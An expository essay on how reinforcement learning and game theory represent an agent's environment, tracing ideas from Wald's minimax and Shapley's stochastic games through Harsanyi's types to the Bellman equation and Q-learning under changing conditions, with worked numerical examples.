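# How models of agents represent the environment, and what rationality they assume of it

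## The agent, the environment and three questions about the environment

Reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, studies programs that learn what to do from rewards. Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Both fields divide the world into an agent, the decision maker whose choices the theory is meant to explain or improve, and an environment, which is everything else. For a chess program, the environment includes the board, the clock and the opponent.

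The agent picks an action, the environment returns an observation and usually a reward (a number whose total the agent tries to maximize), and the cycle repeats. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016), a thesis on reinforcement learning in very general environments, describes this loop as a turn-based game for two players. Usually only the agent gets much attention, but its best action depends on what the theorist assumes about the environment, and those assumptions differ a great deal between theories.

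The modeller chooses where the agent ends and the environment begins. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the third chapter of their textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* (2018), Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto treat anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment. A robot's environment therefore includes its motors and sensors, and a person's includes their muscles. The boundary marks the limit of the agent's control rather than its knowledge. Someone may know exactly how a Rubik's cube works, for example, and still be unable to solve it.

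### The loop in symbols

Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, define the loop while assuming very little about either side. They start with an *interface*: a set of possible actions, at least two of them, and a set of possible observations. A *history* is the sequence of actions and observations so far,

$$h_t = a_0\, o_1\, a_1\, o_2 \ldots a_{t-1}\, o_t.$$

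An *environment* is a function $e(o \mid h, a)$ that gives the probability of each observation $o$, given the history $h$ and the action $a$ that the agent has just taken. A *policy* is a function $\pi(a \mid h)$ that gives the probability of each action after each history. Abel and colleagues see no real difference between an agent and its policy, whereas Aslanides counts an agent as a policy plus a learning algorithm that turns experience into new policies. The functions for agent and environment have the same form, and Abel, Bowling and colleagues observed in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) that swapping actions for observations turns either one into the other.

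Almost anything fits this definition of an environment. Dong, Van Roy and Zhou (2021), in *Simple Agent, Complex Environment*, mention an agent at a computer terminal whose actions are keystrokes and mouse movements, whose observations are pixels, and whose environment is the World Wide Web. Researchers still use these definitions. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) adopts nearly the same ones because they allow for environments that change over time. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives a language-model agent a policy that depends on its whole history, including past rewards.

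Most of the classical theory uses a much narrower environment, the Markov decision process or MDP. An MDP is a tuple $(S, A, P, R)$ consisting of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and the rewards $R(s, a)$. The agent sees the current state, so its policy can be a function of states, $\pi(a \mid s)$, instead of histories. Sutton and Barto's example is a robot that collects empty soda cans and has two states, battery high and battery low. Searching with a high battery leaves it high with probability $\alpha$ and low otherwise. Searching with a low battery drains it completely with probability $1-\beta$, and someone then has to rescue the robot, which gives a reward of −3. Similar probabilities and rewards for waiting and recharging complete the environment. Once the battery is low, how it got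 there doesn't affect what happens next.

That last property is the Markov property. Sutton and Barto treat it as a restriction on the state more than on the world. The state has to contain everything about the past that matters for the future. Aslanides points out that a modeller can always restore the property by including enough history in the state. But the state may then grow at every step, and the agent may not be able to see it. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a study of the environments researchers train agents in, reports that many modern ones violate the Markov assumption, particularly those that involve language, memory or tools.

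Dong and colleagues give a small example in which an agent loses income because its model leaves out relevant history. The agent runs a service station with room for one customer, who pays \$1 on arrival. Slow service is free and finishes in any given step with probability 1/2. Fast service costs \$0.50 per step and always finishes in one step. New customers arrive at a rate that depends on the longest service time among the last dozen customers, because slow service hurts the station's reputation. Always using fast service earns \$0.50 per step, the maximum. One simple agent estimates the arrival rate and treats it as fixed. A second also tries a little fast service to see whether income rises. Both settle permanently on slow service, the second presumably because a few fast jobs in a dozen don't change the longest service time. A third agent, which keeps a running estimate of the long-run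 value of each action, eventually learns the link between its own service and later arrivals.

### Reward, best response and equilibrium

An agent that grabs the largest immediate reward may spoil its later ones, so the usual objective is the *discounted return*,

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

The discount rate $\gamma$, which is at least 0 and less than 1, sets how much future rewards count. With a reward of 1 at every step, the discounted sum of rewards is $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 10 when $\gamma$ is 0.9. Because the agent's actions and the environment's responses can both be random, the agent maximises the expected value of this sum.

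Authors disagree about where the reward comes from. Sutton and Barto place its computation outside the agent, because the reward defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will. Dong and colleagues treat the reward as an expression of the preferences of the agent's designer. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* separates the environment, meaning the world and its dynamics, from the task. None of these views gives the environment a goal, because a reward that comes from outside the agent is still the agent's objective. The soda-can robot's battery, for example, is part of the environment but does not pursue the reward.

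The environment may also contain another decision maker with its own payoffs. A *best response* is a policy that earns a player the most, given what the others do. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies, one per player, each of which is a best response to the rest. In *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, Nash (1950) called best responding "countering" and defined an equilibrium as a set of strategies that counters itself. He proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium, provided that the players may randomise. The definition doesn't specify how players should find an equilibrium, or which to choose if there are several.

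### What to ask about an environment

The first question about each model is what rules its environment follows. The probabilities of what happens next may depend only on the current state, as in an MDP, or on the entire history, and they may stay fixed or change over time.

Does the environment learn? This is hard to pin down, because even an environment that learns is one fixed function from histories to observations. Abel and colleagues treat an agent's learning as switching between simpler policies as it gains experience. They prove that every agent fits this description in infinitely many ways, depending on which simpler policies one starts from. The same is true of environments. Calling an environment a learner therefore means that it is useful to describe it as switching from one behaviour to another because of its experience.

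One question is whether the environment has objectives, since it can react to the agent without having any. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes an oblivious adversary, which, like the weather, does not react to the player's actions, from an adaptive one, which does. It then distinguishes an opponent that aims to hurt the player from one that pursues its own interests. According to Alex's Notes, a reader's online notes on Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook, an automated taxi should count another car as an agent if that car's behaviour is best described as maximising some measure whose value depends on what the taxi does. This test concerns which model predicts the car's behaviour well, and a modeller can apply it without settling what goes on inside the car.

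Independently of these questions, models also differ in whether the environment responds only to the agent's actions or to the policy that produces them.

### One game, four environments

Suppose the agent picks Left or Right in each round. The environment also picks, without seeing the agent's pick, and the agent earns 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't. These payoffs stay the same throughout, and only the environment changes.

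| The other side | Does it learn? | Its objective | What it responds to | The agent's best result per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A coin that lands Left 70% of the time | No | None | Nothing | 0.7 |
| An opponent who knows the agent's probabilities | No | A mismatch | The agent's policy | 0.5 |
| A partner with a shared convention | No | A match | Nothing | 1 |
| A learner that plays the opposite of the agent's most frequent past choice | Yes | A mismatch | The agent's past actions | 1, ties aside |

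Let $q$ be the probability that the agent picks Left. Against the coin it earns $0.7q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q$ on average, which is largest at $q = 1$. So the agent should always pick Left, which earns 0.7 on average. Matching the coin's proportions, 70% Left and 30% Right, would earn only 0.58. The agent gains nothing by randomising in this environment, which is a two-armed bandit, an MDP with a single state.

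If the other side is instead an opponent who knows $q$ and wants a mismatch, the opponent picks Right whenever $q$ is above one half and Left whenever it is below, so the agent earns the smaller of $q$ and $1-q$. Always picking Left earns nothing. The agent does best by tossing a fair coin, which earns 0.5 on average. Game theorists call this game matching pennies, and *Competing neural networks* explains that no pure strategy (one that never randomises) is optimal for either player. In its Nash equilibrium, both players choose Left or Right with equal probability. An opponent who plays that equilibrium looks exactly like a fair coin unless the agent moves $q$ away from one half. The agent would then still earn 0.5 against a fair coin, but would earn less against this opponent, who would start to exploit the change.

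The partner wants a match as much as the agent does. If both know the convention "always Left", both follow it and the agent earns 1. Without a convention, the definition of equilibrium doesn't single out one outcome, because both picking Left, both picking Right and both tossing fair coins are all equilibria. The last earns the agent only 0.5 on average. Nash noted that each player's expected payoff is the same in every equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, but that this need not hold in other games. The agent also can't distinguish a partner who always picks Left from a coin that always lands Left. The partner's objective matters only when something changes. If the agent hurts its left hand and announces that it will pick Right from now on, the partner will switch to Right, while the coin will keep landing Left.

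The learner counts the agent's past choices and plays the opposite of the more frequent one. If the agent has picked Left more often, the learner plays Right. This is *fictitious play* for a player who wants a mismatch. Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes fictitious play as estimating the other players' policies from how often they have taken each action, then playing a best response to the estimate. An agent that knows the rule makes the same choice as the learner and earns 1 in every round that does not begin with a tie between the two counts.

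Ties come up often, though, because each such win brings the counts one step closer together. Suppose the learner always plays Left in a tie and the agent knows it. The agent then alternates between Left and Right, the learner makes the same choices, and the agent earns 1 in every round. If the learner tosses a fair coin in ties, the agent earns an average of 0.5 in every second round, and its overall average falls to 0.75. In both cases the agent picks Left half the time, just as it would in the equilibrium of matching pennies. Its gain comes entirely from the order of its choices, which the learner ignores because it only counts them. According to Murphy's overview, if the agent also used fictitious play, the procedure would converge to the equilibrium, as it does in every finite two-player zero-sum game.

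*Intelligent Players in a Fictitious Play Framework* (Vundurthy, Kanellopoulos and colleagues, 2021) shows how large such gains can be in other games. In its example, a player gets 6 if both sides use fictitious play, and 7 by repeating one action until the opponent adapts to it. Mixing two actions in the proportions 1 to 5 brings 14.17, because that mixture keeps the opponent playing the response that is best for the player. The opponent in this example moves second in each round and includes the player's current action in its count. Against such an opponent, the agent's strategy in the matching game would fail. The agent could match only by moving the counts closer together, and every move apart would be a mismatch, so it could average no more than 0.5.

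The learner adapts to the agent but still fits the definition of an environment. It is even an MDP if the state is Left's lead over Right in the agent's past choices. The opponent who knows $q$ does not fit the definition. Suppose the agent picks Left in the first round, when the history is empty. If the agent always picks Left, the opponent plays Right for certain, but if the agent had a 40% chance of picking Left, the opponent plays Left. The history and the action are the same in both cases but the response differs, which no function $e(o \mid h, a)$ can express. Aslanides's remark that stochastic environments are general enough to model everything, including adversaries, holds for any one fixed policy. But here changing the policy also changes the environment, which violates what *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) calls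 the standard assumption in the field. An environment can also depend on the policy by simulating the agent. One in *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) does this to check whether the agent would have acted the same way if all its past rewards had been zero, and pays +1 if so and −1 if not.

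## Nature as chance and as an opponent, 1944 to 1968

*Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's founding book of game theory, represents luck by *chance moves*. In poker, for example, no player chooses which cards are dealt, so the theory treats the deal as a move by an extra player, usually called Nature. Nature picks each outcome with a fixed probability that the players know, and it has no payoff of its own. The players compare their options by expected *utility*, averaging over Nature's possible moves. Utility is a numerical scale for preferences that also covers gambles.

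This works only if the probabilities are known. Luce and Raiffa's survey *Games and Decisions* (1957) borrows an example from the statistician Leonard Savage. A man is making an omelette and has five good eggs in a bowl. If he breaks a sixth egg into the bowl and it is rotten, he loses all five. He could also break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. A farmer who knows that the egg has a 0.8% chance of being rotten can treat breaking it into the bowl as a lottery with a 99.2% chance of a six-egg omelette. A city boy who has never seen a speckled brown egg has the same three options but no such probability. Luce and Raiffa call the farmer's problem a decision under risk and the city boy's a decision under uncertainty.

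### Wald's game against Nature

Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University, wanted a theory for people in the city boy's position. He thought of statistics as a way to choose actions, and he found a practical case during the war. According to Giocoli's *From Wald to Savage* (2011), a US Navy captain complained in 1943 that tests of naval shells continued long after an experienced officer could have seen which firing method was better. Wald devised a test that is applied after every observation and results in accepting the hypothesis, rejecting it or taking one more observation.

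In Wald's general theory, the statistician doesn't know the true probability distribution $F$ behind the data, only a set of candidates. The statistician chooses a decision function $\delta$, which gives an action for every possible series of observations and is therefore a policy. The *risk* $r(F, \delta)$ is the expected loss from the final decision plus the expected cost of the observations. With a *prior*, meaning probabilities for the candidates before any data come in, the statistician could minimise the average risk. But Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, objected that in many problems no prior exists, or the experimenter doesn't know it. For those cases he thought it reasonable to minimise the largest risk:

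$$\min_\delta \max_F \; r(F, \delta).$$

With gains in place of losses, the same rule is maximin.

Wald had proposed the rule in 1939. After von Neumann and Morgenstern's book appeared, he recast the problem as a two-person zero-sum game in which Nature picks $F$ and the statistician picks $\delta$. Nature neither learns nor reacts in this game, because $F$ stays the same throughout the experiment. But the formula uses the worst $F$ for each $\delta$, so it scores every policy as if Nature knew the policy in advance, like the opponent in the matching game who knows how often the agent picks Left.

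### Four rules and one field

By the early 1950s Wald's rule had several rivals. Write $u_{ij}$ for the agent's utility from act $i$ in state $j$, with $n$ states in all. The four best-known rules are:

- Laplace: maximise the plain average, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_j u_{ij}$.
- Wald: maximise the worst case, $\min_j u_{ij}$.
- Hurwicz: maximise a mixture of the worst and the best case, $\alpha \min_j u_{ij} + (1-\alpha)\max_j u_{ij}$, where $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1.
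- Savage: minimise the largest regret, $\max_j \left(\max_k u_{kj} - u_{ij}\right)$.

Laplace's rule rests on Jacob Bernoulli's principle of insufficient reason, which treats all states as equally likely when there is no evidence that one is likelier than another. The economist Leonid Hurwicz introduced his rule in a series of short notes in 1951. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) discusses these notes. His $\alpha$ measures pessimism, and $\alpha = 1$ gives Wald's rule. In Savage's rule, regret is the difference between what an act yields and what the best act would have yielded in the same state.

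Suppose a farmer must plant one crop without knowing what the weather will be. The first three columns of numbers give each crop's utility, and the rest give its score under each rule, with $\alpha = 1/2$ for Hurwicz.

| Crop | Dry year | Normal year | Wet year | Average (Laplace) | Worst case (Wald) | Halfway between worst and best (Hurwicz) | Largest regret (Savage) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
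| Millet | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Rice | 0 | 0 | 12 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| Maize | 1 | 9 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Beans | 1 | 4 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 |

Each rule selects a different crop: maize for Laplace's, millet for Wald's, rice for Hurwicz's and beans for Savage's. Beans are never the best crop, but Savage's rule selects them because they are never more than 5 short of the best, whereas maize falls 7 short of rice in a wet year.

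In *Games Against Nature*, a memorandum written for the RAND Corporation and published in 1954, the mathematician John Milnor (1951) looked for axioms that would distinguish the rules. Luce and Raiffa list ten of these axioms. All four rules satisfy the milder ones, such as the requirements that relabelling the states must not matter and that an act that is better in every state must rank higher. Each rule violates at least one of the other axioms, and small changes to the farmer's table show these violations.

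If we split wet years into those with early rain and those with late rain, and each crop earns the same in both, there are now four states, though nothing real has changed. Rice averages 6 and maize still averages 5, so the Laplace farmer switches to rice. Milnor's axiom of *column duplication* forbids this switch. Luce and Raiffa raise the same objection using the example of an organism that either stays put or moves, since a more careful observer might count moving left and moving right as separate states. Even if equal probabilities suit only some lists of states, a completely ignorant farmer has no reason to prefer one list over another.

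If the government pays 5 to every farmer in a dry year, whatever they planted, *column linearity* requires that the ranking of crops stay the same, since the choice of crop doesn't affect the payment. But the payment makes both the Wald farmer and the Hurwicz farmer switch to maize, whose worst result is now 5, compared with 3 for millet. A pessimist could defend the switch by saying that dry years are no longer the ones to fear. Luce and Raiffa consider this defence but think most people would accept the axiom once they understood it.

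Savage's rule has a different weakness. If the seed merchant runs out of rice, the farmer who follows Savage's rule switches from beans to maize. Without rice, the largest regret from maize falls from 7 to 2, while the largest regret from beans stays at 5. This violates *row adjunction*, the axiom that adding or removing one act must not change the ranking of the rest. The statistician Herman Chernoff considered this a very serious objection.

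Hurwicz's rule also fails *convexity*, which says that if two acts are equally good, a coin toss between them is at least as good as either. In Luce and Raiffa's example, one act yields 1 in the first of three states and 0 in the others, and another yields 1 in the second and 0 in the others. With $\alpha = 1/4$, each act scores 3/4. The toss always results in one of these acts, but it scores only 3/8 because its expected payoff is at most 1/2 in any state.

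No rule can satisfy all ten axioms. Laplace's rule is the only one that satisfies five of them (a complete ranking, indifference to labels, respect for acts that are better in every state, row adjunction and column linearity), and it violates a sixth, column duplication. The choice between rules therefore depends partly on what "complete ignorance" means. Laplace's rule remains available if it means only that the states' labels carry no information, but not if it also means that splitting a state in two makes no difference. Kenneth Arrow, building on Hurwicz, showed that if this stronger notion is combined with a strict version of row adjunction and a few mild axioms, only the best and worst results of each act matter.

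### Does maximin assume that Nature is hostile?

Critics of Wald's maximin rule usually object that Nature isn't trying to hurt anyone. Luce and Raiffa give a table in which one act yields 0 or 100, depending on the state, and another always yields 1. The rule selects the sure 1, and would still do so if the 1 shrank to 0.00001 and the 100 grew to a million. Critics grant that this caution would make sense against a conscious adversary, who would choose the state in which the other act yields 0.

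Part of this objection is clearly right. In a real zero-sum game, each side's caution supports the other's, because the agent's maximin policy is a best response to the opponent's cautious policy, which the opponent has good reason to use. Luce and Raiffa point out that a game against Nature lacks this mutual support, and they regard the picture of a "diabolical Miss Nature" as often misleading.

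But maximin doesn't require the assumption that nature is hostile. Millet earns at least 3 in every kind of year on the list, whether the weather is hostile, indifferent or kind. A farmer who plants it for that reason is relying on a lower bound, without any opinion about how likely a dry year is. Luce and Raiffa accept this much, and add that extreme caution may suit some situations. Robust MDPs and infra-Bayesianism later built on the same kind of guarantee.

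The reply doesn't settle how much a guarantee is worth. Wald proved that, under fairly weak conditions, a minimax policy is also the best policy for someone who holds a *least favourable prior*, the prior under which even the best policy does worst. For the farmer, certainty of a dry year is such a prior. Millet beats maize on average only if the probability of a dry year is above one half, or above three quarters if all other years are normal. If even rough weather records suggest that dry years are less common than that, the farmer may not want to give up maize's higher average for a guarantee of 3 instead of 1. The case for maximin is much stronger when the worst outcome is ruinous or when there are no records. Even then, the guarantee covers only the states in the table, so a plague of locusts could still leave the farmer with nothing.

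### Shapley's stochastic game

Wald's Nature makes a single choice. Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, described a world that moves from state to state while two players act in it. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, call this the first general dynamic model of a game. Each player's environment consists of a chance process with fixed probabilities and an opponent with objectives.

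The two-player zero-sum version is a tuple $(S, A, B, a, p)$:

- $S$ is a finite set of states, $1, \ldots, N$.
- $A$ and $B$ give each player's finite set of actions in each state.
- $a^k_{ij}$ is what player 2 pays player 1 in state $k$ when they choose actions $i$ and $j$.
- $p^{kl}_{ij}$ is the probability that the game then moves from state $k$ to state $l$.

In each state the probabilities add up to less than 1. The remainder, at least some $s > 0$, is the probability that the game ends. Both players know all of this and choose at the same time.

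Let $\operatorname{val}[M]$ be the value of an ordinary one-round zero-sum game with payoff matrix $M$, meaning the most that player 1 can guarantee on average by randomising. If $v_l$ is the value of the whole game starting from state $l$, then

$$v_k = \operatorname{val}\Big[\,a^k_{ij} + \sum_{l} p^{kl}_{ij}\, v_l\,\Big] \quad \text{for every state } k.$$

Each state becomes a one-round game whose payoffs include the value of the next state. The values appear on both sides of the equation that defines them, so a proof that a solution exists is required. *Shapley's Stochastic Games* (Kalogiannis, 2021) sets out the argument in modern notation.

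Putting any guess at the values into the right-hand side gives a new guess. If two guesses are at most $d$ apart in every state, their payoff matrices differ by at most $(1-s)d$ in any entry, because play continues with probability at most $1-s$. Changing the entries of a matrix by at most some amount cannot change its value by more than that amount, since player 1 could keep the same mixture of actions and lose no more than that. The two new guesses are therefore at most $(1-s)d$ apart. Each repetition multiplies the gap by at most $1-s$, so all starting guesses lead to the same solution, which is the only one.

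That solution is the value of the game because payoffs in the distant future add almost nothing to the total. If no single payoff exceeds $M$ in size, all the payoffs after round $t$ are together worth at most $(1-s)^t M/s$, which goes to zero as $t$ grows. Each player also has an optimal *stationary* strategy, which uses the same probabilities every time the game is in a given state.

As a check, suppose the agent plays the matching game against an opponent who wants a mismatch, and the game ends with probability 1/10 after each round. There is one state, and the equation is $v = 0.5 + 0.9v$, so $v = 5$. Starting from a guess of 0, the procedure gives 0.5, then 0.95, and each step removes a tenth of the remaining error.

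An MDP is the special case in which player 2 has only one action in every state. Player 2 then has nothing to decide, $\operatorname{val}$ reduces to a maximum, and the equation becomes

$$v_k = \max_i \Big[\,a^k_i + \sum_l p^{kl}_i\, v_l\,\Big].$$

*Stochastic Games* calls this the "dynamic programming model" and notes that a constant probability $s$ of ending has the same effect as discounting future payoffs by $\gamma = 1-s$. If the biased coin replaces the opponent in the matching game, the agent can earn 0.7 per round, so $v = 0.7 + 0.9v$ and the value rises to 7.

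If an opponent sticks to one stationary strategy, the model can likewise treat the opponent as part of the environment by averaging the payoffs and transitions over the opponent's actions, which leaves the agent with an MDP. If the opponent learns, those averages change during play. This is the central difficulty of learning in Markov games, the reinforcement learning term for Shapley's games.

Shapley's proof depends on the game having a chance of ending. Gujar describes the Big Match, a game with no such chance. Every day player 2 picks 0 or 1, and player 1 scores a point for predicting the pick correctly. If player 1 ever predicts 1, both players must repeat that day's choices forever. The players care about the long-run average score. If player 1 never predicts 1, player 2 can always pick 1, and player 1 scores nothing. If player 1 predicts 1 with some fixed daily probability, player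 2 can always pick 0, and player 1 is eventually locked into a wrong prediction. No stationary strategy therefore guarantees player 1 an average above 0.

Shapley's equation gives the Big Match a value of half a point per day at every discount rate. Jean-François Mertens and Abraham Neyman later proved that zero-sum stochastic games also have a value without discounting, equal to the limit of the discounted values, as Attia and Oliu-Barton (2018) recount in *A formula for the value of a stochastic game*. So player 1 can get arbitrarily close to half a point per day, but only with a strategy that depends on the history.

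### Harsanyi's types

Shapley's players know each other's payoffs, and Luce and Raiffa treated such knowledge as part of what makes something a game. Players often lack it. A bidder at an auction rarely knows what the painting is worth to the others. Their bids also depend on what they think it is worth to the bidder, so the bidder has to form beliefs about their beliefs, and so on without end.

In three papers of 1967 and 1968, the economist John Harsanyi got round this by returning to the chance move. Before play begins, Nature draws a *type* for each player, which contains everything the player knows privately, such as their own payoffs. Nature draws the whole list of types $t = (t_1, \ldots, t_n)$ from one probability distribution $p(t)$, the *common prior*, and shows each player only their own type. A player who doesn't know what another player wants is then uncertain about the result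 of a draw, much as a card player is uncertain about an opponent's hand.

A strategy $\sigma_i$ now gives player $i$ an action, or a mixture of actions, for each type. In a *Bayesian Nash equilibrium*, every type of every player chooses an action $a_i$ that maximises

$$\sum_{t_{-i}} p(t_{-i} \mid t_i)\; u_i\big(a_i, \sigma_{-i}(t_{-i}), t\big),$$

where $-i$ stands for everyone except player $i$. The sum is the player's expected utility, given their own type and the strategies of the others.

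In the matching game, suppose the other side is, with probability $p$, a partner who wants a match, and otherwise an opponent who wants a mismatch. If the agent always picks Left, the partner picks Left and the opponent picks Right, so the agent earns $p$. When $p$ is 0.8, this is an equilibrium that earns 0.8. Always picking Right is another equilibrium, and tossing a fair coin is a third. When $p$ is 0.3, the agent would do better by switching to Right, but then both types would switch too. In the only equilibria, the agent tosses a fair coin and earns 0.5.

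Harsanyi's device requires players to have a probability for every combination of types, update it by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence, and maximise expected utility. Giocoli traces the foundation for these requirements to Savage, whose *Foundations of Statistics* (1954) derived personal probabilities from consistent preferences. Luce and Raiffa show how to measure such a probability. If someone is indifferent between \$65 for certain and \$100 if some event happens, and also between \$65 for certain and an 80% chance of \$100, their probability for the event is 0.8. Luce and Raiffa concede that people's answers to a series of such questions are usually inconsistent at first and need revising.

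The prior must also be *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose $p$ is 0.8 and the agent knows this, but the other player believes that the agent takes it to be 0.3. The other player then expects a coin toss and is indifferent between Left and Right, so the agent can no longer count on them to pick Left. The common prior also means that players in the model can disagree about the probabilities only if they have seen different things.

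The device cannot be used when players know too little about each other's preferences to form a prior over their types. Ilan Nehama studied such games and returned to Wald's rule in a refined form.

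## The fixed environment of early reinforcement learning

Harsanyi's players have to reason about what other players know and want. Early reinforcement learning used a much simpler environment, the Markov decision process (MDP). It came from *dynamic programming*, a method the mathematician Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s for planning a series of decisions. An MDP is indifferent, meaning that it has no aims and that the probabilities of what happens next are the same whatever policy the agent follows. It is also stationary, so these probabilities never change, and Markov, so they depend only on the current state and action.

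### The Bellman equation

Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest expected discounted return that any policy can earn from state $s$. The *Bellman optimality equation* expresses it through the values of the states that may come next:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s') \Big].$$

Shapley's equation reduces to this one when the second player has nothing to decide. Deriving the simpler equation from the definition of the return takes four steps, and the last three rely on an assumption about the environment.

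1. Split the return into the next reward and the rest, $G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma G_{t+1}$. This is only algebra.
2. Average over the environment's possible responses to action $a$. The Markov property allows the formula to use $R(s,a)$ and $P(s' \mid s,a)$ without mentioning how the agent got to $s$.
3. Write $V^*(s')$ for the best expected return from the next state onwards. This uses the Markov property again, and also stationarity, because the agent reaches $s'$ one step later. If the laws were different by then, $s'$ could have a different value.
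4. Choose the action with the largest total. This uses indifference, since the comparison assumes that $R$, $P$ and $V^*$ stay the same whichever action the policy prescribes in $s$. An environment that responds to the policy itself can break this step.

If the laws change on a known timetable, a weaker version of the equation still holds, with $V_t$ on the left and $V_{t+1}$ on the right. But the agent needs a separate value function for each time step, and it has to know the future laws.

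Suppose the agent runs a fishing boat on two lakes. Each day it either fishes where it is or moves to the other lake, which takes all day. Fishing earns 2 a day in the east and 1 in the west, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Staying in the east forever is worth $2/(1-0.9) = 20$. From the west, moving east is worth $0.9 \times 20 = 18$, while staying there forever is worth 10. So $V^*$ is 20 in the east and 18 in the west.

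An agent that knows $R$ and $P$ can solve the equation by repeated substitution, which converges for the same reason as in Shapley's game, with $\gamma$ in place of $1-s$. Sutton and Barto warn that this is often impractical. Backgammon, for example, has about $10^{20}$ states, and solving the equation exactly would have taken thousands of years on the fastest computers of their time.

### What counts as the environment

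Sutton and Barto draw the boundary between agent and environment at the limit of the agent's control, not of its knowledge. A robot's own motors are therefore part of its environment, and the three assumptions have to hold for them too. If a motor wears, the environment's laws change even if the room stays the same.

One machine can contain several boundaries between agent and environment. Sutton and Barto describe a robot in which one agent makes high-level decisions that form part of the state for another agent, which carries them out. In their driving example, a driver's actions could be defined as muscle twitches, pressure on the accelerator or the choice of a destination, and each definition gives a different environment.

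They also place the reward outside the agent, even when the robot's own hardware computes it, because an agent that could set $R$ would set it to the maximum in every state. $P$ would then make no difference in the Bellman equation, and neither would which lake had fish. A reward outside the agent can still be badly chosen. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture them even when doing so loses the game.

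### Q-learning and its guarantee

The Bellman equation is of little direct use to an agent that doesn't know $R$ and $P$. Christopher Watkins's doctoral thesis of 1989 introduced a way to find the solution from experience alone. *Q-learning* keeps a table with an estimate $Q(s,a)$ for each state and action. The correct entry, $Q^*(s,a)$, is the expected return from taking $a$ in $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. When the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$ and arrives in $s'$, it changes one entry:

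$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b)\,\big].$$

The new estimate is a compromise between the old one and what has just happened, and the step size $\alpha$ sets the weight of the new information. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that every entry converges to $Q^*(s,a)$ with probability 1 under these conditions:

- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.
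- The step sizes are below 1, and for each state and action they satisfy $\sum \alpha = \infty$ and $\sum \alpha^2 < \infty$.
- Rewards are bounded, and their averages and the transition probabilities depend only on the state and action.

The first condition lets the estimates recover from any starting values. The second makes the steps shrink fast enough for random fluctuations to die out. A step size of $1/(n+1)$ on the $n$th try of an action satisfies both.

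The proof turns the agent's experience into a card game. Each card records the state, action, reward and next state of one step. To replay an action, a player goes down the deck from the most recent card, looking for a card with the same state and action. The player accepts each matching card with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise keeps looking. An accepted card supplies the reward and the next state, and play continues with the older cards below it. If the player reaches the bottom of the deck, the game ends with the initial estimate as the reward.

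This game is itself an MDP, and the current Q-table contains exactly its optimal values. As the deck grows, the game's rewards and transitions approach those of the real environment, so the Q-table approaches $Q^*$. The argument requires the environment's laws to be fixed because it treats all the cards as samples of the same process.

### When the laws change midway

Suppose the fishing agent starts with correct estimates and fishes the east lake for 1000 days. At the east lake, it values fishing at 20 and moving west at $0.9 \times 18 = 16.2$. Then the east lake runs out of fish. Fishing there is now worth 8.1, and moving west is worth 9, because the west lake still yields 1 a day.

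With a step size of $1/(n+1)$, the agent hardly reacts. On the first empty day it computes $0 + 0.9 \times 20 = 18$ and weights this by about one thousandth, so its estimate falls from 20 to 19.998. If we ignore occasional exploratory trips, it fishes the empty lake for about 7,200 more days, almost 20 years, before the estimate drops below 16.2. In the card game, this step size makes every matching card equally likely to be accepted, and after 1000 empty days half the cards still describe a lake full of fish.

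The theorem still holds after the environment's laws change once. It allows any starting values, so the estimates will eventually converge to the new correct ones, but it sets no limit on how long this takes. If the laws keep changing, the estimates have no fixed values to converge to.

A constant step size helps a lot. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the estimate falls by 1% a day, and the agent leaves after 21 days. Sutton and Barto recommend constant step sizes for changing problems for this reason, although such step sizes violate the theorem's condition on the second sum. With a constant step size, the estimates never settle if catches vary randomly.

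Suppose instead that the east lake stays the same and the west lake improves to 5 a day. An agent that has stopped exploring never finds out, whatever its step size, because it fishes only the east lake, where nothing has changed. *Adapting the Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Changing Action Spaces* (De la Rosa, Dusparic and Cardozo, 2026) reports a failure of this kind. The agent had to find a goal on a grid of 81 squares, and the goal switched between opposite corners every 300 episodes (an episode is one attempt, after which the agent starts again). Ordinary Q-learning with a constant step size of 0.1 needed 256 episodes on average to recover from the first switch. By the second and third switches it had almost stopped exploring, and it didn't recover from either within the 300 episodes available.

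One version returned to full exploration whenever its rewards shifted noticeably, and it recovered each time, in 136 to 175 episodes. But in a traffic simulation, de la Rosa and colleagues found that a test for reward shifts missed a drop in traffic because the new rewards lay within the range of earlier ones.

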